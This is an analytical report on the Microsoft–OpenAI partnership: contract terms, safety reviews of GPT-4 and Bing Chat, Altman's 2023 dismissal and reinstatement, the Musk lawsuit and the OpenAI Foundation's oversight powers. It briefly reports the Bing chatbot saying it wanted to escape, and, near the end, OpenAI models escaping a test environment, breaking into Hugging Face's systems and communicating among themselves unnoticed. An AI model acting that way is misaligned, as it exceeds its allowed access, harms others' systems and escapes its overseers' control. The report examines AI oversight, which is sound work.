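The panel's verdict had fewer consequences than the board's once did. If the panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, but it would keep its licence to the models. OpenAI still had a financial reason to seek an early verdict, and Microsoft had one to resist it.

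### April 2026: the clause disappears

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement the same day (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI and Microsoft said that the terms between them had not changed. Azure would remain the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, even when a customer came through Amazon. An API is an interface that lets other companies' software use a model for a fee, and a stateless API keeps no memory between requests. The definition of AGI and the process for confirming it also stayed the same.

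Two months later, the companies rewrote most of these terms. *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, a Decoder article citing The Information, reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell products on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft worried that the plan could breach the Azure contract, and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes personally with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. This account attributes the renegotiation to a dispute over distribution rather than a new view of the risks of AGI.

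In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now sell all its products through any cloud provider and that the total revenue it had to share with Microsoft would be capped. Microsoft (2026), which published the same terms, lost its exclusive licence but no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own sales, reportedly 20% of what it earned from OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft would also receive its share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

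| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on Microsoft's investment | Capped | Uncapped; stake of about 27% | Uncapped |
| Licence to models | Exclusive; technology before AGI only | Exclusive until AGI; rights continue through 2032 | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
| Confirmation of AGI | OpenAI's board, with a reported profit test | OpenAI declares, expert panel verifies | No effect on model licence or revenue share |
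| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Fixed percentage | Continues until panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Sales through other clouds | Restricted | API products on Azure only, with exceptions | Allowed, but products ship first on Azure |

Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. That seems right for the model licence and the revenue share, which now have fixed end dates. Under the October agreement, Microsoft would also have access to research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The companies did not mention this access in April, so the panel may still have a small role.

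Ending the AGI clause removed OpenAI's incentive to declare AGI early and Microsoft's incentive to rush sales before an uncertain deadline. But if OpenAI built a system in 2027 that met its charter's definition of AGI, Microsoft could license it for about five more years. The contract once released OpenAI from Microsoft's claims to such a system. Now any decision to withhold it for the sake of the mission has to come from OpenAI's own governance, including the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

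### How the revenue cap and the stake affect release dates

The revenue share is capped at $38 billion, according to reporting by The Information cited in GeekWire. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) projects that payments will reach the cap around 2028. The research firm Sacra estimates that OpenAI might have paid about $135 billion without the cap, according to INDmoney's *OpenAI Confidentially Files For IPO*. The cap should therefore leave OpenAI with much more cash, some of which could pay for a delay in deployment.

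The cap also changes how much Microsoft gains from each extra sale. The companies have not published OpenAI's percentage, so this example assumes 20%. If OpenAI postponed a model and permanently lost $1 billion in sales, Microsoft would lose $200 million under an uncapped revenue share. If OpenAI would still reach the cap in 2028, Microsoft would receive its full $38 billion, but $200 million of it would arrive later. A two-year wait for that $200 million costs about $19 million at 5% interest. Once OpenAI has reached the cap, a delay would not cost Microsoft any revenue-share payments.

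The rest of the loss shifts to OpenAI. Under an uncapped share, OpenAI would lose $800 million of the $1 billion, because it would have paid Microsoft the other $200 million. With a cap that OpenAI is certain to reach, its total payment is fixed, so it loses almost the whole $1 billion. The cap therefore weakens Microsoft's reason to press for an early launch and strengthens OpenAI's. If sales were too low for OpenAI to reach the cap by 2030, Microsoft would again lose the full $200 million.

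Microsoft's stake in OpenAI now matters much more than its share of OpenAI's revenue. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 27% stake would be worth about $230 billion. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A late model could lower the share price just before the sale, but an accident that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost Microsoft about $23 billion. The stake therefore gives Microsoft a reason to want both fast growth and adequate testing.

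### How the Azure terms and the licence affect release dates

The $250 billion Azure commitment is about 19 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still listed these purchases as planned at the end of October 2026. The companies have not disclosed the payment schedule or whether the contract is take-or-pay. Spread evenly over seven years, the bill would be about $36 billion a year, not far below OpenAI's annualized revenue in August 2026. Of the current terms, this commitment probably puts the most pressure on OpenAI to keep increasing sales, although the company could use idle capacity for research during a short delay.

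Microsoft is under less pressure, because a month of extra testing would do little harm to its income from OpenAI. That income, including the revenue share, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to CentrumXP. This is twice the cash Microsoft had invested since 2019, though it also had to pay for the data centres. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

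A longer delay could matter more to Microsoft if it threatened OpenAI's ability to pay. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion, roughly three months of bills at that year's average rate. OpenAI also accounts for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Microsoft therefore has good reason to worry about anything that makes OpenAI's investors or lenders nervous.

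The rule that products ship first on Azure resembles the parity clause that FTC staff found, but it gives Microsoft priority rather than equal treatment. It applies unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this exception requires both conditions, so if Microsoft lacked the right equipment but decided to install it, OpenAI might have to wait before selling the product through Amazon. The companies have not disclosed how long Microsoft can take or how long its head start lasts. Like a parity clause, the rule can delay launches on other clouds but cannot force OpenAI to finish a model sooner.

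The non-exclusive licence reduces what Microsoft gains from any one release, because customers can now buy the same model elsewhere. Microsoft said on its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that it had begun selling its own MAI models to commercial customers and was adapting OpenAI's technology to cut costs. If an OpenAI release is late, Microsoft can offer some customers an alternative, so it has less need to press for a launch. However, the competition may push OpenAI to release sooner.

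Microsoft's licence to build products on OpenAI's models may also let it decide when the public first uses a model. In 2023, Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before OpenAI released the model under its own name. It is unclear from the published terms whether OpenAI could now stop Microsoft from launching a product based on a model that OpenAI was still testing. If it couldn't, the model could reach users through Microsoft even if OpenAI postponed its own release.

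## Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 and OpenAI's internal safety review

Microsoft could put OpenAI's models into its own products, so a safety review that covered only OpenAI's launches would have missed Microsoft's. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Over the next two years, Microsoft tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing search users in India, then launched a Bing chatbot that behaved erratically. OpenAI's executives also disagreed over whether a later model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, needed a review.

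Much of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which witnesses testified under oath. But Musk has his own AI company, xAI, and OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The judge told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. That may be why witnesses talked more about who had told the truth than about the results of the safety tests.

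### What the Deployment Safety Board did

Microsoft described the board in a policy paper for the British government, announced on 27 October 2023 in *Progress with our AI commitments*. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment", which would include its use in a product such as a search engine.

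Staff wrote up how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. Their account included adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations where appropriate. The review also covered the discovery of new abilities in the model. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, because filters and other safeguards can make a product safer than the model inside it.

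Microsoft did not name the board's members, and neither company seems to have published a list. It is also unclear how many seats each company had, how the members reached decisions and whether they could veto a launch. Later testimony suggests that OpenAI's executives thought the review was required unless the legal department granted an exemption. But if the board could only advise, an executive could go ahead with a launch despite its objections.

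A joint board could in principle cover both companies' launches, and Microsoft's members might have added some caution, since Microsoft had a large business to protect. But Microsoft also wanted OpenAI's models in its products, so its members would have had to oppose their own employer to stop a Bing launch.

### The test in India

The most detailed account of the Indian test comes from Madhyamam, an Indian news organisation, which reported that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 there without the safety board's clearance, although OpenAI had advised against the test. OpenAI's leaders reportedly did not know about it at the time. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

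Parts of this account are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI advised against the test, someone there must have known about the plan, even if its leaders did not. It is fair to criticize Altman for his silence at the meeting only if he knew about the test by then. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

Microsoft's account has changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". Its spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft has since confirmed that they did. The statement to Semafor may still have been accurate, because the tests could have begun with older models and moved to GPT-4 later. In its October 2023 policy paper, Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models the safety board had reviewed but gave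 no date, so the review may have come after the tests.

The sworn evidence is thinner. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified for Musk's side in May 2026 that the model posed no great risk but that the precedent mattered. Her distinction is sensible. A search engine running GPT-4 could mislead or upset people, but it was unlikely to cause a disaster. But if companies skip the review when little is at stake, their staff will find it harder to insist on one when a model is dangerous. Musk's lawyer also raised the test with David Schizer, a law professor, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, was giving his opinion of facts the lawyer had described, so his answers don't help establish what happened.

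The partnership made the test possible because OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft had its own search engine, data centres and users. Microsoft needed little more from OpenAI to give the public access to the model.

Microsoft's funding could explain why OpenAI did so little about the early use of GPT-4. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, relayed evidence that the chatbot was running in India in late 2022 and already causing trouble. If GPT-4 was in use by then, the test came shortly before Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023. A company expecting that much money has a strong reason not to accuse its investor of breaking a safety agreement. However, no published testimony shows that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

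Competition from other chatbots probably mattered less. The trouble in India dates from around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, before Google had released a rival. Whatever its motive, Microsoft did not wait for the review, so the review did not protect the Indian users.

### The Bing chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group of Bing users. Nadella presented the new Bing as a challenge to Google, which dominated web search. Within days, users reported insults, falsehoods and sulking from the chatbot. Fortune (2023) described a conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine and said it loved him.

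Microsoft quickly limited the number of exchanges in each conversation. It explained in its policy paper that it set the limit to reduce "conversational drift", because the chatbot tended to go astray in long exchanges. Microsoft needed months of further work before it could allow long conversations again.

According to the same paper, before the launch Microsoft worked with OpenAI on extensive adversarial testing of the model, and its own experts carried out numerous rounds of such testing on the chatbot. Microsoft also released the chatbot in stages so that it could fix problems before more people had access. But its testers either missed a fault that ordinary users found in days or did not think it serious enough to delay the launch.

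Before the launch, OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft to move slowly because a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 was likely to give inaccurate and strange answers. Users in India had also complained, although some of them may have been using an older model. After the launch, a Microsoft executive wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been available in several markets for a year with no complaints of this kind. He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have missed some, Semafor reported. A staged release helps a company fix faults only if someone reads the complaints.

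Bing's users may also not have benefited from some of OpenAI's safety work. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a post on a web forum, says that OpenAI had already trained a version of GPT-4 with human feedback when Bing Chat launched, but that Bing used a different version. In this kind of training, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the answers they prefer. If the post is right, the GPT-4 that OpenAI released under its own name in March was safer than the version Microsoft had already released.

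Microsoft released GPT-4 in Bing while OpenAI urged caution, so OpenAI's own patience did not protect Bing's users. Microsoft does not seem to have pressed OpenAI to release the model sooner. The partnership gave Microsoft access to the model, but competition with Google better explains the hurry, because Microsoft would have had the same reason to rush if it had built the model itself. Microsoft's concern for its reputation, which might have made it a cautious partner, did not prevent the launch, but it probably helps explain why the company fixed Bing quickly.

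The safety board's role is hard to judge because neither company has published its conclusions. The board may have reviewed GPT-4 before the launch and either missed the fault or accepted it, or it may have reviewed the model only afterwards, in which case Microsoft had gone ahead without it a second time. But capping the length of conversations is simple, so if Microsoft had acted on the warnings, it could probably have avoided the worst exchanges without delaying the launch.

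### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026, former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No."

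Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model.

Peters does not say which model this was. According to Business Insider, McCauley identified it as GPT-4 Turbo in her own deposition. Business Insider also places the disagreement before a launch in India, but that detail probably belongs to Microsoft's earlier test. Either McCauley or the reporter may have confused the two events.

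Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. If Murati was describing the same model, she contradicted his claim that there was no review. A lawyer's contention is not evidence, while Murati was under oath and had arranged the review herself, so her version deserves more weight.

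Altman does not seem to have answered Murati's allegation specifically. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he said, under cross-examination about his credibility, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He may have misunderstood the lawyers. A lawyer might give a qualified answer about whether an updated version of an approved model counts as new, and a busy executive might remember a simple one. Murati's evidence is good proof that the two men gave different accounts, but weaker proof that Altman knew his was wrong.

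Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her a possible motive to damage OpenAI. But she called her criticism "completely management related", and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive when the directors dismissed him in 2023. That makes her less likely to have invented the story.

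No published evidence connects Microsoft with the attempt to skip this review. Microsoft stood to gain from an early launch through its share of OpenAI's revenue, but OpenAI stood to gain more, and a chief executive who wanted to launch quickly needed no encouragement from an investor. The model got its review because Murati doubted what Altman had told her and checked. If she had believed him, the model might well have been released without one.

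OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 also suggests that some of the pressure came from inside the company. Khaleej Times reported that Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. But she too described a failure by OpenAI's management and did not attribute the release to Microsoft.

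Partner money may also have changed OpenAI's priorities gradually. Campbell testified that the company became less focused on research and more on products, and that it dissolved both of its teams for long-term safety. When an investment like Microsoft's pays for only part of a developer's computing, the developer needs products to pay for the rest, and staff who work on products gain importance. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman said a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful. They disagreed about whether OpenAI had to build the most powerful models to make AI safe, and the history of its safety reviews can't show who was right.

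After the directors dismissed Altman, Campbell signed a letter calling for his return because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she believed would be even less committed to safety. She also thought that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, so she had no obvious reason to criticise his company.

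### Testing to a fixed launch date

In December 2023, OpenAI published a new safety framework. OpenAI created a Safety Advisory Group, with experts from across the company, to oversee risk assessment and help its leaders and directors make safety decisions. The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that executives would decide whether a model was safe to deploy and that the directors could reverse their decisions. The directors could therefore block releases, a power that does not appear in the published description of the Deployment Safety Board. To use it in time, they would have to know about a launch beforehand, and they apparently had not known about ChatGPT or the Indian test in advance.

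OpenAI's preparations for GPT-4o in 2024 show how a review can proceed when the company has already chosen a launch date. An OpenAI representative quoted in Sun Journal said the time for testing was going to be tight. The team therefore held practice runs before it had the finished model, and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Company leaders, including Murati, agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested if the tests turned up anything alarming.

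Having an earlier version to fall back on makes it much cheaper for OpenAI to delay a new one. Suppose the new version would bring in $1.0 billion in its first month and the earlier one $0.7 billion. OpenAI could lose $1.0 billion in sales if it postponed the whole launch by a month, but would lose only $0.3 billion if it launched the earlier version on the planned date. Testers who found a problem would then have a better chance of persuading executives to delay the new version. But a fallback doesn't give testers more time to find a fault, and they may miss one if the launch date is too close.

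Microsoft has come to favour external oversight of advanced AI models. In its 2023 policy paper, it supported government licensing of highly capable models. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. If a testing law also covered products, it would apply to a partner's search engine as well as a developer's own service, and neither company's executives could waive it.

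## The removal and return of Sam Altman, and who controls OpenAI now

OpenAI's directors relied on its executives for the information they needed to oversee releases, and by late 2023 most directors no longer trusted Sam Altman to provide it. They dismissed him as chief executive on 17 November but took him back five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him resigned. The dispute was about Altman's honesty and management rather than the timing of a particular release, but it tested whether a nonprofit board could overrule the commercial interests around a developer. If a board can't remove a chief executive, it will also find it hard to hold back a model he wants to launch.

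### What the directors had the power to do

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit governed and controlled the for-profit subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission. A majority of them could dismiss the chief executive without consulting anyone outside the board. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a formal role in governance.

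Six people sat on the board: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner, and Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo. Bloomberg Government reported that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. At the other directors' request, he wrote a report that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. According to Piedmont Exedra, the directors relied partly on this report when they voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* recounts Toner's testimony that Murati, then chief technology officer, had also supplied documents.

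### From dismissal to reinstatement

The directors announced Altman's removal on Friday 17 November and made Murati interim chief executive. They gave little public explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman also left the company that day.

On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers drew up the paperwork for a new company that could employ people leaving OpenAI. Nadella testified that he didn't want the staff to set up on their own or "get picked off by these recruiters" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). He said a mass departure would have been very bad for both companies.

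By the end of the weekend the directors had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Murati had privately supported Altman's dismissal while discussing his possible return with him. When he asked her during the crisis whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", she replied, "Sam this is very bad," Fortune (2026) reported.

By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had publicly offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left OpenAI. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and stepped down.

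On Tuesday, while Altman was negotiating his return, he discussed possible new directors by text message with Nadella, Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. GeekWire's account of the messages names 14 candidates besides the three who formed the new board, though Microsoft did not seriously propose all of them. Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". He suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's links to Amazon, and he half-jokingly suggested himself. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who was the only one of the other 11 to join the board later.

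Nadella acknowledged that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI, which is an odd reason to keep someone off a charity's board. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to "make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". He also testified that Altman and other insiders had started the discussions about board members, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, GeekWire reported.

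That evening Altman proposed a board of three: D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman would be chief executive but not a director. Smith considered Summers "too risky a proposition". Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it", evidently because he thought he needed Microsoft's consent. Summers joined the board despite Smith's doubts.

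By 22 November the directors, including Sutskever, had voted to reinstate Altman. Three of the four who had dismissed him left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman rejoined the board in 2024.

### Why the directors reversed their decision

The directors kept their legal powers throughout and used them to bring Altman back because they had come to expect that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart. Sutskever testified that he feared the instability would destroy the company, and he called his change of mind "a Hail Mary". Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati backed Altman's return because she believed the company was at catastrophic risk. Both gave the danger to OpenAI as their reason, so their support for his return is not evidence that they had come to trust him.

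Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. She said the offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff could have led the directors to reinstate Altman even if they cared only about the mission, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose they thought an OpenAI without Altman was worth 100 to the mission, an OpenAI with him was worth 60, and an OpenAI whose staff had gone to Microsoft was worth 10. Let q be the probability that the staff would leave if the directors refused to reinstate him. Refusing is then worth 100 − 90q on average, which exceeds 60 only if q is below about 44%. If the staff had nowhere to go together, the directors might have put q at 20% and refused. With jobs waiting at Microsoft,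 they might have put it at 80%, which would have made refusing worth only 28.

The offer was so effective because Microsoft already held a licence to OpenAI's technology through the partnership and owned the data centres that ran it. The staff could therefore have resumed much of the same work there. Another employer could have matched their salaries, but it would have had neither the licence nor the supercomputers. However, the published testimony mentions no threat by Microsoft to cut off computing or withhold money. Other recruiters were already approaching the staff, so the directors would have faced some risk of departures even if Microsoft had done nothing.

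Employees also had money at stake. In late 2023 they were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, in a deal that newspapers reported would value OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, which gave them a strong reason to want him back. They had less reason to leave, since anyone who went to Microsoft could have lost the chance to sell unless Microsoft made up the loss. Signing the letter carried little risk for each person, and the more people signed, the less likely it became that any of them would have to resign.

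Some signed for other reasons, such as Campbell's fear that Microsoft would care less about safety. Loyalty to Altman must have influenced many others, though the testimony doesn't show how much it mattered compared with money.

The directors made things worse for themselves by explaining so little. They had a written report of serious accusations, yet Nadella said he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement. He called how they handled the dismissal "amateur city" and guessed that jealousy or poor communication lay behind it. A fuller explanation on the first day might have kept some of the staff from signing, and might have made it awkward for Microsoft to offer Altman a job. But it might not have been enough, since Sutskever and Murati knew the evidence as well as anyone and both ended up supporting his return.

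The threat of a mass departure was therefore the immediate cause of the reversal. The directors' silence probably helped the threat spread, and Microsoft's offer made it believable. There is a strong case that Microsoft influenced the outcome, and it did so by being the obvious place for the staff to go. The share sale probably mattered too, though the testimony does not show how much.

### What the verdict in Musk's lawsuit left undecided

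Musk wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the October 2025 restructuring and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $134 billion for what he called a breach of charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

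The Decoder (2026) reported, citing the verdict form, that the jurors answered only questions about the deadline. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that it also left open whether a donor can bring such a claim. The state usually enforces a charity's obligations, but California's attorney general had declined to join the case.

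Both sides had evidence on the question the jury never reached. In a November 2017 journal entry, Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it became a benefit corporation months later. His stake is now worth about $30 billion. Nadella acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants or research it had produced. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Brockman's stake shows that insiders gained a great deal, but OpenAI could have made its founders rich and still carried out its mission.

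Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The appeals court would first have to consider whether he had sued in time. Even if he won there, the case would probably return to the lower court, and a ruling on the mission could be years away.

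### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, objected. Under the plan OpenAI carried out in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

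The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them, regardless of how much of the company it owns. It received 26% of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion, slightly less than Microsoft's stake of roughly 27%. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of the restructuring, estimates that new share issues may have reduced the Foundation's stake to 22.3% by March 2026. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

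It is harder to say whether the Foundation got a fair price. Schizer testified that under the 2023 terms, OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion before every investor reached its cap. The nonprofit would have received about $6 billion of that, and then all remaining profit. If OpenAI had paid out its full $852 billion valuation on those terms, the nonprofit would have collected about $583 billion, around three times the present value of its stake. This calculation leaves out the annual rise in the caps and everyone who invested after 2023. OpenAI also might never have reached that valuation while it capped investors' returns. Taylor, who now chairs both boards, testified that the new structure attracts a broader range of investment and so makes the mission more likely to succeed.

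The directors of a public benefit corporation normally decide for themselves how to weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders, as The Fletcher School explains. The attorneys general secured a stricter rule for OpenAI. On safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

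The Foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee, a group of its directors who oversee how the whole enterprise develops and releases models. The committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even when a model has met the company's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings, and the company must give him the information it gives its directors.

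The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds a contract between the Foundation and the company that in effect gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, the dispute goes to a court in San Francisco, so the state could sue to enforce the terms without the doubts about standing that surrounded Musk's claim.

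### Which weaknesses of 2023 OpenAI has repaired

The clearest improvement is that the Foundation can halt a single release, which is a milder remedy than dismissing the chief executive. Halting a release costs the company some sales but is much less likely to make its staff resign. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

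Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The two delays partly answer him, but OpenAI has not published which models they affected, how long they lasted or what they cost the company. The lack of resistance could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for delays that did little harm to the business.

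The directors in 2023 struggled to find out what was happening inside the company, and the committee may have the same trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Employees had noticed the agents communicating with one another as early as May. The coalition Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about this at the time. The coalition also found no evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company, which would leave the work to part-time directors. Taylor described the Foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

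A committee like this depends on employees speaking frankly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI dismissed all three of them from its safety and alignment staff. They argued that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right, the committee will hear less about problems however much authority it has.

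The directors' independence has improved slightly. In the summer of 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to prevent "fragmented governance". Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July run Nubank and BNY, both large customers of OpenAI.

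In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings without a vote, so his appointment met the condition that a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation met it about seven weeks before the deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Unlike the candidates Nadella suggested in 2023, he comes from a safety background. But the directors with commercial ties would still make up a majority, six of 11.

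None of the conditions requires the directors to explain themselves when they halt a release or dismiss an executive. The company must report publicly on its mission every year, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to list the committee's delays in that report. An annual report would come too late in a five-day crisis. If the committee blocked an important model, it would need to persuade employees and investors almost at once, which the directors failed to do in 2023.

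The threat of staff leaving defeated the board, and OpenAI has done least to address it. Microsoft can still use OpenAI's models through 2032 and is now free to pursue AGI by itself. But OpenAI now employs thousands of people, who would be harder to move in a weekend, and it can buy computing power from several companies. A stock market listing would add another pressure, because halting a release could cut the value of employees' shares within hours.

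The duty to consider only the mission may protect against such pressure less than it seems to. The directors of 2023 already had a duty to the mission, and Toner's testimony suggests that they reinstated Altman partly because of it, since a ruined OpenAI could not have carried the mission out. A director today could reason the same way about a delayed model. Lost revenue would harm shareholders, which the director must ignore, but it would also leave less money for the computing that OpenAI says its mission requires. The published conditions rule out every interest except the mission in a safety decision, including the company's own financial interest, but they don't specify whether money needed for the mission counts as part of it.

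## Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia: money for OpenAI that depends on conditions

Four months after its restructuring, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. Amazon would hold back most of its money until certain conditions were met. Such conditions can give a developer a reason to rush a release only if releasing a model helps to meet them.

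### What Amazon agreed to pay, and when

On 27 February 2026, Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI shares on 31 March and another $35 billion, 70% of the total, later. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a securities filing published the same day, the company could buy any part of the remaining shares whenever it liked. It had to buy all of them if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares on a US stock market.

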